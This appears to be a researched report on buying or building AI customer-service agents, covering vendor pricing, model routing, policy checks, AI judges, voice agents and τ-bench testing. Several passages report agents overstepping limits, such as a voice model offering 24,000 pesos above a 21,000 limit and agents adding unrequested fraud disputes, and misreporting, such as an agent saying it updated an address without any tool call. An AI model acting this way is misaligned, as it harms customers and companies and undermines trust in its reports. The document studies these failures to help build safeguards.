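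Conversation records show why customers get in touch and what the agent did about it. A monthly report with a resolution rate and some popular topics is a poor substitute. The company needs the full transcripts and a log of every tool the agent called, in a format its own analysts can search. Ghostwriter's suggestions are useful, but a company that receives only the suggestions can't check whether the tool missed something, or whether its suggestions are skewed towards changes that raise the number of resolutions Sierra can bill.

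Building in-house gives a company the most control, as at Nubank, whose engineers write and test its agents, but the company has to pay for the engineers. Suppose an in-house team of ten costs $2 million a year and computing costs 10 cents per contact. The company in the earlier example had fixed costs of $500,000 and paid $1 per billed resolution, or 50 cents per contact. Building in-house would save it 40 cents per contact but add $1.5 million in fixed costs, so it would break even at 3.75 million contacts a year.

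That calculation assumes that the company's own agent performs as well as the vendor's. If it resolved 45% of contacts instead of 50%, the extra work for staff would cost about $930,000 a year at that volume. A vendor that has built hundreds of agents has a good chance of resolving five percentage points more contacts than a new team, at least in the first year. For most companies, that likely advantage is a stronger reason to buy than the vendor's price.

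### Leaving the choice of model to the vendor

Sierra tells clients they don't need to worry about which language model to use. It says it runs on more than 15, some from the leading developers, some that anyone can download and some of its own.

There is a good case for letting the vendor choose the models. A phone call needs quick replies, while a dispute over a complicated insurance policy needs a model that can read a long document without inventing details, and models that reason well often get worse when they have to answer fast. ZenML's *Building Production-Scale Voice and Multi-Modal Customer Experience Agents* (2026) reports that Sierra uses 10 to 15 models for each turn of a conversation. About a third of the requests go to the most capable models, a third go to models that classify the customer's message, and a third prepare for steps the agent may need next, so that a caller doesn't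 wait in silence. A client choosing every model itself would have to test each one on its own task and repeat the work whenever a developer released a new one.

Using models from several developers also protects against breakdowns. When one developer's service slows down, Sierra automatically sends the work to an equivalent model from another. ZenML notes that this flexibility was essential on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, when many retailers are busy at once. Platforms offer similar protection. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a design for Agentforce that responds to a problem with the main provider by sending the request to several models at once and using the first answer.

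The client gives up some control over the agent's behaviour in return. Sierra says that the systems beneath an agent "may shift in real time" but that customers should not notice a difference. That is a design goal, but different models respond differently to the same instructions. Nubank's engineers saw this when they tried a newer model, but they knew when they had made the change, so they knew where to look. A client that doesn't know its vendor has switched models may spend days searching its own procedures for the cause.

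A client may also not know which companies process its customers' conversations. A bank might have approved one AI developer after months of checks and rejected another, yet an automatic switch could send a conversation to the rejected one. Large buyers are already making demands about how their suppliers' AI works. JPMorgan Chase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), a letter to suppliers, sets out what they must ensure under new AI laws. A smaller company has less power to dictate terms, but it can still ask for a list of the developers involved.

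Sierra also decides what happens when computing capacity runs short, and it drops lower-priority tasks first. Whether that suits the client depends on which tasks count as low priority. A shop might accept losing the agent's product suggestions for an hour, but not its fraud checks.

The vendor's costs also influence its choice of model. A vendor that charges per outcome makes more profit if it moves to a cheaper model, provided the billed resolution rate holds up. It therefore has good reason to avoid models that fail outright, but less reason to avoid one that gives curt answers, because a conversation can still count as resolved when the customer leaves annoyed without saying so.

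Most companies can sensibly let the vendor choose the model if they keep some control in other ways. The vendor should record which model produced each answer and give notice before it changes a model that makes decisions about money or identity. The company should run its own set of test conversations after a model change. A retailer that handles simple customer requests may need nothing more, while a bank will probably also want the right to exclude particular model developers.

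### Letting another company answer first

Sierra wants AI agents to become every company's "digital front door", the first thing a customer meets. Companies that use outsourcers already leave that first contact to someone else's staff, and many have done so for decades. An AI vendor has some advantages over an outsourcer. It can answer a sudden surge of calls without hiring, and it has usually solved the same technical problems for dozens of other clients. Phone agents are particularly hard to build because the software has to cope with accents, background noise and callers who interrupt. If Sierra's claim about its launch times is right, a company that starts from scratch could spend a year reaching the quality that a specialist can deliver in weeks.

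But a company can lose knowledge of its customers when an AI agent takes their calls. Suppose the kettle shop's carrier starts marking parcels as delivered when they are still at the depot. Front-line workers who take 30 such calls in a morning will notice and tell someone. An AI agent may correctly settle each claim with a refund, and nobody at the shop learns that the carrier is at fault until the refunds appear in the accounts. The software could spot the pattern sooner than people would, since it has a transcript of every conversation, but only if somebody at the shop sets it to look and reads the results.

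A company can keep some of this knowledge by sending a small random share of easy contacts to its own staff. In the example with a million contacts at $5 each, sending 2% of them would cost at most $100,000 a year. The company would also have a comparable group of customers to measure the agent against, and would still employ people who know how to do the job.

The same vendor often serves direct competitors. Sierra's named customers include the banks BNY, JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC and Santander, and each benefits from what Sierra learned with the others about handling a lost card. A contract can stop the vendor using one bank's conversations to improve another's agent, but the vendor's engineers will still know what worked. This hardly matters for delivery queries, because no shop gains an advantage from knowing how another traces a parcel, but it matters more for cancellations, because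 a rival could benefit from knowing which offers persuade customers to stay. Several banks that share a vendor could also lose their agents on the same day, and a backup language model wouldn't help if the fault were in the vendor's own software.

The most serious objection to using a vendor is how hard it is to leave. A company that changes outsourcers can give the new one the same procedures and systems, but an AI agent is harder to move. ZenML reports that Sierra's visual tool for designing conversations produces agents in Sierra's own programming toolkit. A departing client would keep its policies, help articles and order system, but would have to rebuild the agent. It would also lose the small corrections that made the old agent reliable, unless someone had recorded them elsewhere.

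If rebuilding the agent costs $400,000 and a rival vendor charges 20 cents less per resolution, a company with 500,000 billed resolutions a year would save $100,000 a year by moving and take four years to recover the cost. Its current vendor could therefore charge noticeably more than competitors and still keep the contract. The company is worse off if it has dismissed the staff who used to answer those contacts, since it can't fall back on them while it rebuilds.

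A vendor can also be sold. Some companies use Fin with Zendesk's help desk, and if Salesforce's purchase of Fin goes through, they will be buying their AI agent from one of Zendesk's main competitors. Salesforce charges about twice Fin's price for its own Help Agent. It has not said that it will raise Fin's price, but a client whose contract is up for renewal in 2027 has reason to ask about pricing before the deal closes.

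A company can make it cheaper to leave a vendor by preparing from the start. It should keep the test conversations and the master copy of each procedure in its own files, and the vendor's version of each procedure should be derived from that copy. It should also keep control of its phone numbers and call-routing software, so that it can redirect a type of contact to staff or another agent within hours. At least one employee should understand in detail how the agent works. These precautions cost little compared with the contract, but the company still has to negotiate the exit terms.

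A shop whose contacts are mostly delivery queries should probably begin with the agent offered by the supplier of its existing service software, and turn to a specialist if that agent does badly in a trial. Building makes sense for a company with several million contacts a year, engineers who can maintain the agent, and conversations it would rather not share with a vendor that also serves its rivals. A large company can also do both, buying an agent for delivery and password queries and building one for cancellations. It would then have to pay to connect both agents to its systems, and a customer who asks about a late parcel and then decides to cancel would have to switch from one agent to the other.

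## Building the agent from the company's procedures

Whether a company builds its agent or buys one, somebody has to turn its written procedures into instructions that software can follow. Gupta and colleagues, who worked for the digital bank Nubank, have published an unusually full account of how the bank did this, from the first procedure to tests with live customers. Their employment there explains the detail and is also a reason to read the results with some care.

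### What the model reads at each turn

A language model has only the information from its training and its input, and it processes that input again on each pass through the loop. Nubank builds the input from five parts, which the examples here apply to the kettle shop.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's role, tone, limits and compliance rules | Never discuss another customer's order |
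| Routines | The company's procedures as ordered steps | Verify the customer, check tracking, ask about neighbours, then consider a refund |
| Reply templates | Approved wording that the agent adapts | An apology for a missing parcel |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool does, what it needs and when to use it | "Look up an order" needs an order number |
| Working memory | Facts gathered so far and the current step | Address confirmed, and the neighbour hasn't seen the parcel |

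Nubank gives each part its own version number. If complaints about tone rise after a change to the templates, the engineers can restore the old templates without changing the refund routine.

The model picks a tool by reading its description, so a vague description leads to wrong choices. Nubank's descriptions include example calls and explain when not to use the tool. Its tools also return only the fields the model needs. A carrier's system may return dozens of fields, and a model that sees them all might quote an internal sorting date to the customer as the delivery date.

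### Identity checks, repeatable actions and logs

Gupta and colleagues advise writing prompts only after building the systems that hold data and carry out actions, because those systems outlast any particular model. The first requirement is a secure identity check, which controls whose data the agent can reach.

Every action must also be safe to repeat. Suppose the shop's agent requests a $60 refund and the connection drops before the payment system confirms it. If the model tries again, the customer may receive $120. The usual remedy is to attach a reference number to each request, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number. Nubank also lets its agents confirm an outcome to the customer only after the tool has reported success.

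The system logs the inputs, output, delay and errors of every tool call, and masks sensitive fields. Logs help most when they show which step went wrong. In the system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, engineers can trace a wrong answer to a misread request, a missing rule or a bad final choice. When a conversation goes to staff, the worker sees the agent's attempted reply and the evidence behind it, and can correct either. Corrections go into a review queue instead of changing the rules directly, so one worker's mistake doesn't automatically become company policy.

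### Why fixed sequences belong in code

A prompt can tell the model to check the carrier's tracking page and then the shop's order system, and the model will usually do so. But if a model gets each of five required steps right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole sequence correctly only about 90% of the time. Over a million contacts, nearly 100,000 would have a missing or misplaced step.

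Nubank combines such steps into one tool. The model requests the delivery status once, ordinary code makes both look-ups in the right order, and the model receives a single answer. This is also faster. The model still handles tasks that need judgement, such as working out whether "send it to my sister's" means a new address or the one already on file.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows that agents can fail to follow a written rule when no code enforces it. In its test, a business customer had suffered an outage, and the policy required the agent to offer a 30-day extension and then, if the customer declined, a 50% service credit. The customer turned down the extension and demanded a refund. Every agent had the rule in its input, but the agents recorded the credit offer in only 14 to 20 of 30 trials, depending on how the researchers supplied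 the policy.

### Answering "Where is my card?"

Nubank's card-delivery agent has just three tools. One retrieves the customer's profile and address, another checks the tracking status and expected delivery date, and the last sends a replacement card. Its routine has five steps:

1. Greet the customer and establish what the problem is.
2. Retrieve the tracking data.
3. Compare the delivery status with the expected date.
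4. Ask questions that suit the type of address, such as whether a courier can get into the apartment building, whether a concierge takes deliveries, or whether the address is a PO box.
5. Offer a replacement card if the problem remains.

A help article can explain that cards sometimes end up with a concierge, but the fourth step of the routine makes the agent ask about this when a customer has one.

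The engineers built up to this in stages. They started with an agent that could only search, then added the routine, the tracking tools, a way to detect frustration, and the ability to replace a card without involving staff. Later versions limited the length of replies because the agent had become wordy. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same bank, lists one version that stopped the agent reissuing a card it had recently replaced. A payment system that ignores duplicate requests wouldn't prevent the second replacement, because a customer who asks again on another day is making a new request.

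### Analysts' labels and AI judges

Nubank's engineers needed to know whether each new version of the agent was better, but staff could not read thousands of conversations a week. So the engineers used AI judges, language models that read a conversation and answer one question about it, such as whether the agent collected a proper delivery address.

To check the judges, three operations analysts labelled each sample conversation pass or fail and wrote down their reasons. The majority verdict became the correct answer. The engineers then tuned each judge's prompt with a program called GEPA, which used a stronger model to revise the prompt based on the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons. GEPA kept the most promising versions over about 500 rounds.

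Tuning lengthened the prompt for the delivery-address judge, for example, from about 12 lines to about 80. With the first prompt, the judge marked the agent down for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted tracking information or had confirmed the address on file. With the tuned prompt, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a new card, then whether the bank is posting a physical one, and then whether it is going to the address on file. The judge checks that the agent asked for every part of the address and at least one extra detail, such as an apartment number, only if the card is going elsewhere. In that case, the agent fails if it just asks for the "complete address".

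| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner verdict | First prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card replacement | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The address judge's result is weaker than it looks, because Nubank kept only 27 of the 90 labelled conversations for the final test and the tuned judge beat simple guessing by three conversations. The delivery-data judge still gets more than one verdict in four wrong. That error rate is tolerable for comparing two versions of an agent if the errors affect both equally, but not for deciding whether the agent treated a particular customer properly. Gupta and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a fifth judge, which assesses whether the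 agent resolved the problem completely.

They also measured whether different models gave the same verdicts, using Cohen's kappa. Plain percentage agreement flatters judges who nearly always say "pass", because they would agree often by luck. Kappa removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges each pass 80% of conversations, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high.

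For the card-replacement judge, agreement (kappa) between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was 0 with the first prompt, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same verdict. Tuning raised it to 0.745. GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. The paper presents this as stability across vendors, but all seven models in the comparison came from OpenAI and may make the same errors. Even near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, since two judges can both misread the same kind of conversation.

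### Live tests of five agents

Nubank compared its agents with older systems by randomly assigning live customers to one or the other. It measured customer satisfaction by transactional net promoter score (tNPS), which comes from a survey just after the contact that asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, and ranges from −100 to 100. The self-service rate is the share of cases that finish without staff, which is closer to containment than to resolution.

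| Agent | Gain in tNPS | Gain in self-service rate | tNPS compared with expert staff | Implied starting gap to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 | −47 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 | −63.6 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 | −11.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 | −39.4 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −18.5 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the staff's score stayed the same. On that basis, the largest gains seem to have come where the older system was worst. Debt management improved most but still finished furthest behind staff. That agent helps people with overdue loans compare repayment plans, so it has to get the sums right while talking to worried customers. Nubank attributes the lower self-service rate for product explanation to temporary failures in requests to the language model.

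The comparison probably understates the staff's lead over the agents. Nubank scores AI and staff separately, and staff receive the contacts that the agent couldn't finish, including those from frustrated customers.

The design also can't show how much the method contributed. In card delivery, the starting agent could not look up a customer's card, so almost any agent with the right tools should have beaten it. The engineers tried ten versions and reported the gain from the best, which tends to overstate the result slightly. Gupta and colleagues give neither the number of customers nor a margin of error for the 37-point gain. They show that versions the AI judges failed less often tended to get higher tNPS, but they had already used the judges to discard unpromising versions.

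In the follow-up, card management, which replaced the card-delivery agent and handles a wider range of card problems, scored 36.7 points higher than its predecessor on tNPS (95% confidence interval 32.8 to 40.6). This is hard to reconcile with the table, where card delivery was 10 points behind staff and card management was 1.1 behind, a gain of only about 9 points. The two tests probably covered different customers, including some whose card problems the older agent could not solve.

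Alcobaça and colleagues later replaced the model used for card management, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Self-service rose by a further 8.8 points with no clear change in tNPS. In simulated conversations, Qwen3.5 had failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so the engineers rewrote its prompt before customers used it.

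The results were more modest in a live test against a better older system. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an eight-day comparison between a new agent and a scripted bot that already covered 29 types of request. The agent automated 80.8% of conversations, compared with 63.3% for the bot, and staff time per customer fell by 30%. Customers rated the agent slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45. A company with a decent chatbot should expect a result more like this one than a 37-point jump in satisfaction.

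### Holding the agent to company policy

A routine covers the situations its writers expected, but the agent must also follow company policy when a customer argues, changes her mind or asks for several things at once. Researchers have tested several ways to enforce policy from outside the agent, mostly with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers from the τ²-bench benchmark.

The cheapest way to make an agent follow company policy is to check its actions with ordinary code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into rules that check each tool call before it runs. The rules rely on tool results and the customer's messages, never on what the agent says it has done. In airline service, the checks cut the share of the agent's record changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in retail from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent used a fairly small model, so a leading model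 would probably break fewer rules even without the checks. The checks add only microseconds because they don't call a language model.

The rules are difficult to write. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract them, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the user. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults of this kind. A company that has AI write its rules should first test them on old conversations to see which legitimate requests they would block.

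A code gate also controls only the agent's actions, so if the kettle shop's gate caps refunds at $50, the agent can still promise the customer $60.

Some rules depend on what was said in the conversation, such as a rule that the agent must explain a fee before charging it. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second language model reads the whole conversation whenever the agent tries to change a record. It compares the request with a checklist drawn from the policy, then either allows it or blocks it and names the missing step. This takes longer than a check written in code. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system, their simulated conversations took 74% more time.

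Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, go further by turning the policy into a map of steps and branches. A separate model finds the customer's place on the map before each reply and tells the agent what to do next. They measured pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of four attempts, with GPT-5.4 as the agent:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
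| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| POLICYGUIDE | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The telecom result shows that a map is useful for long procedures such as fixing a phone, which takes many diagnoses and instructions, many of them carried out by the customer on the handset. The agent might not change any company records during this work, in which case PolicyGuard has nothing to check. The retail differences are too small to count as real.

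Putting the same map in the agent's own prompt, with no outside model to track progress, lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35% on a smaller set of retail tasks. Better documents alone may therefore not stop an agent from skipping steps.

POLICYGUIDE's extra model costs about 40 cents a conversation, which would use up $400,000 of the $525,000 saving on the million contacts in the earlier cost example. An agent can also get past the model by immediately repeating a blocked request. Rules about money and identity therefore belong in code, and a separate model makes more sense for long procedures where mistakes are expensive.

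Another way to limit the cost is to check only the difficult requests. In Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, a quick call to the model labels each conversation simple or complex. A request such as "Exchange the kettle if you have a blue one, otherwise refund me" would be complex, because the agent must remember the second option while it checks the first. Complex conversations stay on a more careful path, where the agent can ask the customer about conflicts and must re-examine each change before making it.

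Chen and colleagues identified such conflicts in 61 of 114 retail tasks. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least three of four runs. The careful path raised the number of these 61 tasks solved from 37 to 45 in one set-up, from 48 to 53 in a second and from 41 to 45 in the third. But in the second set-up, which used ChatGPT 5.5 as the agent, the number solved among the 53 simpler tasks fell from 48 to 36, so the total across all 114 tasks fell from 96 to 89.

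The extra checks probably didn't cause that fall, because Chen and colleagues say every retail conversation sent to the careful path came from the 61 tasks with conflicts. Random variation between runs may have caused it. If such variation can change the result by 12 tasks, gains of four or five are weak evidence that the method works.

### What a phone agent needs

A phone agent needs all of this and must also recognize speech accurately, reply quickly and handle callers who interrupt. Developers usually build one by connecting three programs, one to turn speech into text, one to choose a reply and one to read it aloud. Newer speech models take in and produce audio directly.

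*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at a freight-technology company. Two agents used the three-program design, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, a speech model from OpenAI. All three negotiated with the same recorded truck operator.

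| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a reply | 2.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Error rate, all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate, sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Stopped talking when the caller murmured "uh-huh" or similar | 26 of 28 times | 21 of 22 times | 20 of 29 times |
| Registered a deal after an "ok" spoken over the agent | 3 of 15 calls | 2 of 15 calls | 0 of 15 calls |

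People usually answer each other within a fifth of a second, so all three agents were slow. Each tool call added about one second, more than the difference in delay between any two designs. Combining two look-ups into one tool could spare the caller a noticeable silence, and saying "one moment" can make the rest of the wait feel shorter.

The overall error rate does not show which mistakes cost money. When the recorded caller corrected "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred", the speech recognition in the first two systems usually left out the "five hundred", and the agents carried on with the wrong figure. An agent should read back any amount, date or account number before acting on it.

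In one Pipecat call, an interruption led the agent to register a deal the caller had not accepted. The agent had begun to raise its offer when the caller said "ok" to show he was listening. He had heard only the beginning of the message, but the conversation log contained all of it, including the final request for agreement, so the model treated the "ok" as his answer. Developers can reduce this risk by logging only the words the caller heard and requiring a clear yes after the full question.

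In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a tentative interpretation becomes a stored fact or an action. They argue that deciding whether a caller has stopped speaking is separate from deciding whether the agent knows enough to act. A caller who says "cancel my order" and pauses may be about to add "if it hasn't shipped". The agent can reply at once, but it should wait to cancel the order until the request is clear.

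GPT-Live was the best at listening, but it was harder to control. It often started speaking before a tool had returned a result, and a speech model that does this can make a promise before a check in the code can block it. In 61 of 77 calls, it offered the caller at least one form of compensation that the tool had not recorded. In one call, it offered 24,000 pesos, above the company's limit of 21,000, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried.

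The test used one speaker, recorded with a headset and no real phone line, so live calls would probably be slower and harder to hear. A buyer should also measure the delay from the caller's end, because Pipecat's own figure left out 9% of the caller's wait and LiveKit's left out 22%. The two systems looked almost equally fast on those figures.

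## Testing the agent before launch

A company can find many of an agent's mistakes before launch by testing it on simulated customers. The most widely used design is τ-bench (tau-bench), a public test that Sierra released in June 2024. One language model plays the customer and another works as the agent. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent succeeded, mainly by looking at what changed in the company's database.

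### A customer with a script

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its agent has a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change records. The simulated customer has a script that the agent never sees, and the customer can't see the agent's tool calls.

In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In the script, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

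The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't do both. The agent has to find her account and order, look up the cheapest pet bed and chair, and work out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Then it must tell her both figures, get her agreement and register the bottle's return, with the refund going to her credit card.

The code compares the final database with a correct version that the researchers prepared in advance. The agent passes only if it returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and included both "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. It can word its replies as it likes and look things up in any order.

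This kind of scoring works only if the script leads to a single correct result. If Davis's script didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different one each time, and a good agent would fail by chance. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and looked for such ambiguities in the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

The scoring also misses some policy breaches. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would pass, because the database would look the same. To catch this, a company has to check the transcript as well, with code or with AI judges like Nubank's.

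### Newer versions and current scores

In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra's researchers have since made the test harder twice (dates from the website of Barres, who co-wrote the later versions). In June 2025, τ²-bench added technical support for mobile phones, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. Scores fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of acting alone (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., 2026, *DUPLEXWORLD*). In March 2026, τ³-bench added phone calls and a bank with a large collection of documents.

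The airline, retail and telecom tests are now fairly easy for the best models. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reran them in English after correcting a scoring error.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (largest version) | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

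OpenAI has released newer models since then, and they may score higher. Differences of a few points mean little because there are only 50 airline tasks and 114 each in retail and telecom. Anyone can download the weights of every model in the table except GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company doesn't need the most expensive model to do well on these tasks.

Yano and colleagues built a Japanese version of the three older domains. Claude Fable 5 led the proprietary models on it, with 90.7% in airline, 84.5% in retail and 99.4% in telecom. Many models did worse in Japanese than in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 92.7% on telecom tasks in English and 64.6% in Japanese. A company that serves customers in several languages therefore has to test the agent in each of them.

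The banking tasks are much harder. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the bank has 698 documents, and a task requires an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The agent has to discover that the policies on disputes and credit limits affect each other and that it must handle the requests in a particular order. It must also refuse a later claim that contradicts policy.

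The best model at the March launch, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of these tasks. It solved only about 40% even when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed, so search was not its only problem. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% with about half as many searches per task. It searched more precisely, and searched again when the customer brought up something new. In the latest results from the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

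Sierra also found that many models do what the customer asked and then add something she didn't ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only wanted a new card. τ-bench catches these extra actions because it checks the whole database, not just whether the new card is on its way.

### Getting it right every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent treats the same problem the same way twice. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is:

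pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the mean over all tasks. Suppose an agent tries three tasks eight times each and succeeds eight, six and zero times. For k = 4, the second task scores C(6, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%. The mean of 100%, 21% and 0% is 40%, although the agent succeeded in 58% of its trials.

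An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Real agents do better than this calculation predicts because their failures cluster in particular tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard, its pass^8, the rate at which it solves a task on all eight attempts, would be 2%, but it was about 25%. GPT-5.5's 37.4% on the banking tasks would likewise imply a pass^4 of 2%, but Sierra measured 20.6%.

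This clustering lets a company have staff handle the types of contact an agent fails on from the start, which wouldn't be possible if the failures were scattered at random across every type. Repeating each test several times shows whether an agent's failures are clustered or random.

The number of customers who get a wrong result depends on the average error rate, regardless of how the errors cluster. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time makes 20,000 mistakes in a million contacts. If each mistake takes $5 of staff time to fix, the total is $100,000, not counting any money the agent gave away or the customers who never complained.

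### Phone calls

Agents do worse on the phone. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks into calls, with the same database checks. A model wrote the caller's words and a speech program read them aloud. Both the clean and the realistic versions used phone-line compression. The realistic version added different accents, street noise, muffled speech and brief gaps in the sound, and its callers coughed, interrupted and spoke to other people in the room.

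| Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Text, GPT-5 with reasoning | 85% |
| Text, GPT-4.1 without reasoning | 54% |
| Phone, clean audio | 31–51% |
| Phone, realistic audio | 26–38% |

The ranges cover speech models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In most cases, switching from text to speech caused a larger loss than adding noise and accents did.

On the retail tasks, accents lowered scores by an average of 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied greatly, with xAI's agent falling from 48% to 30% while Google's barely changed. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the exact figures may not hold for real callers. A buyer should still ask for results on its own customers' accents.

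Researchers examined 91 failed calls on tasks that models could solve under easier conditions, and found that the agent caused 77 of the failures and the simulated caller caused 14.

| Agent's first serious error | Failed calls |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, such as skipping part of a request | 29 |
| Misheard words | 26 |
| Invented facts or actions | 12 |
| Failing to respond | 5 |
| Running out of time | 5 |

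Mishearing does the most damage at the identity check, because an agent that can't find the account can't do anything else. The agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. A company can reduce this problem by looking up the account from the caller's phone number or sending a code by text message. In another call, an agent told the customer it had updated her shipping address without calling any tool. Nubank guards against this with a rule that a tool must report success before the agent says a task is done.

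Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score by a speech model rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of that gain came from one xAI model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it answers. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test on the same model and got 52.1%. Bhosale and colleagues got 49% from it on harder calls, in which the agent has to look up the rules itself. The model's score therefore ranged from 49% to 67%, depending on the calls and who ran the test.

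Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.0 of τ-voice, and its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. Phonic 1 leads the firm's current leaderboard with 79.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra with 74.5%, Grok Voice 3.0 with 71.6% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking with 68.6%. The comparison is slightly uneven because OpenAI's model ran with extra instructions that had it pass reasoning and tool calls to a second model. Even so, phone agents are now much closer to text agents than they were in March.

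The firm also has people talk to the agents to complete errands such as booking a dental appointment. Grok Voice 3.0 made the correct final tool calls in 94.8% of these conversations, against 71.6% with simulated callers. The errands are probably simpler than the τ-voice tasks, which would explain the gap. A company whose callers mostly book appointments can expect results closer to 94.8%.

Sierra's researchers disagree with Bhosale and colleagues about how much the subject of a call matters. Ray, in *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, attributes 94.8% of failures to weak general conversational skills and recommends fixing those before tuning an agent for a particular industry. That would favour specialist vendors such as Sierra, which can spread the cost of this work over many clients. In the *DUPLEXWORLD* tests, however, one system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on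 the subject, although the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The two findings are compatible if general conversational skills determine which agent is best, while the subject determines whether that agent is good enough.

### Faulty tasks and patient customers

Some of the failures in published scores come from errors in the test. Researchers at Princeton found problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, answers that contradicted the airline's policy, and requests about dates that had already passed. The best agent on their leaderboard for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, solved 58.8%. The best score on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which includes only the 26 sound tasks, was 83.1%. A buyer comparing an old score with a new one might mistake the effect of repairing the test for an improvement in the model.

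Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* includes corrections from Amazon and Anthropic, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the agent had to choose between several payment cards without enough information, so it passed or failed by luck. On six airline tasks that they repaired and translated, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 27.8% to 77.8%.

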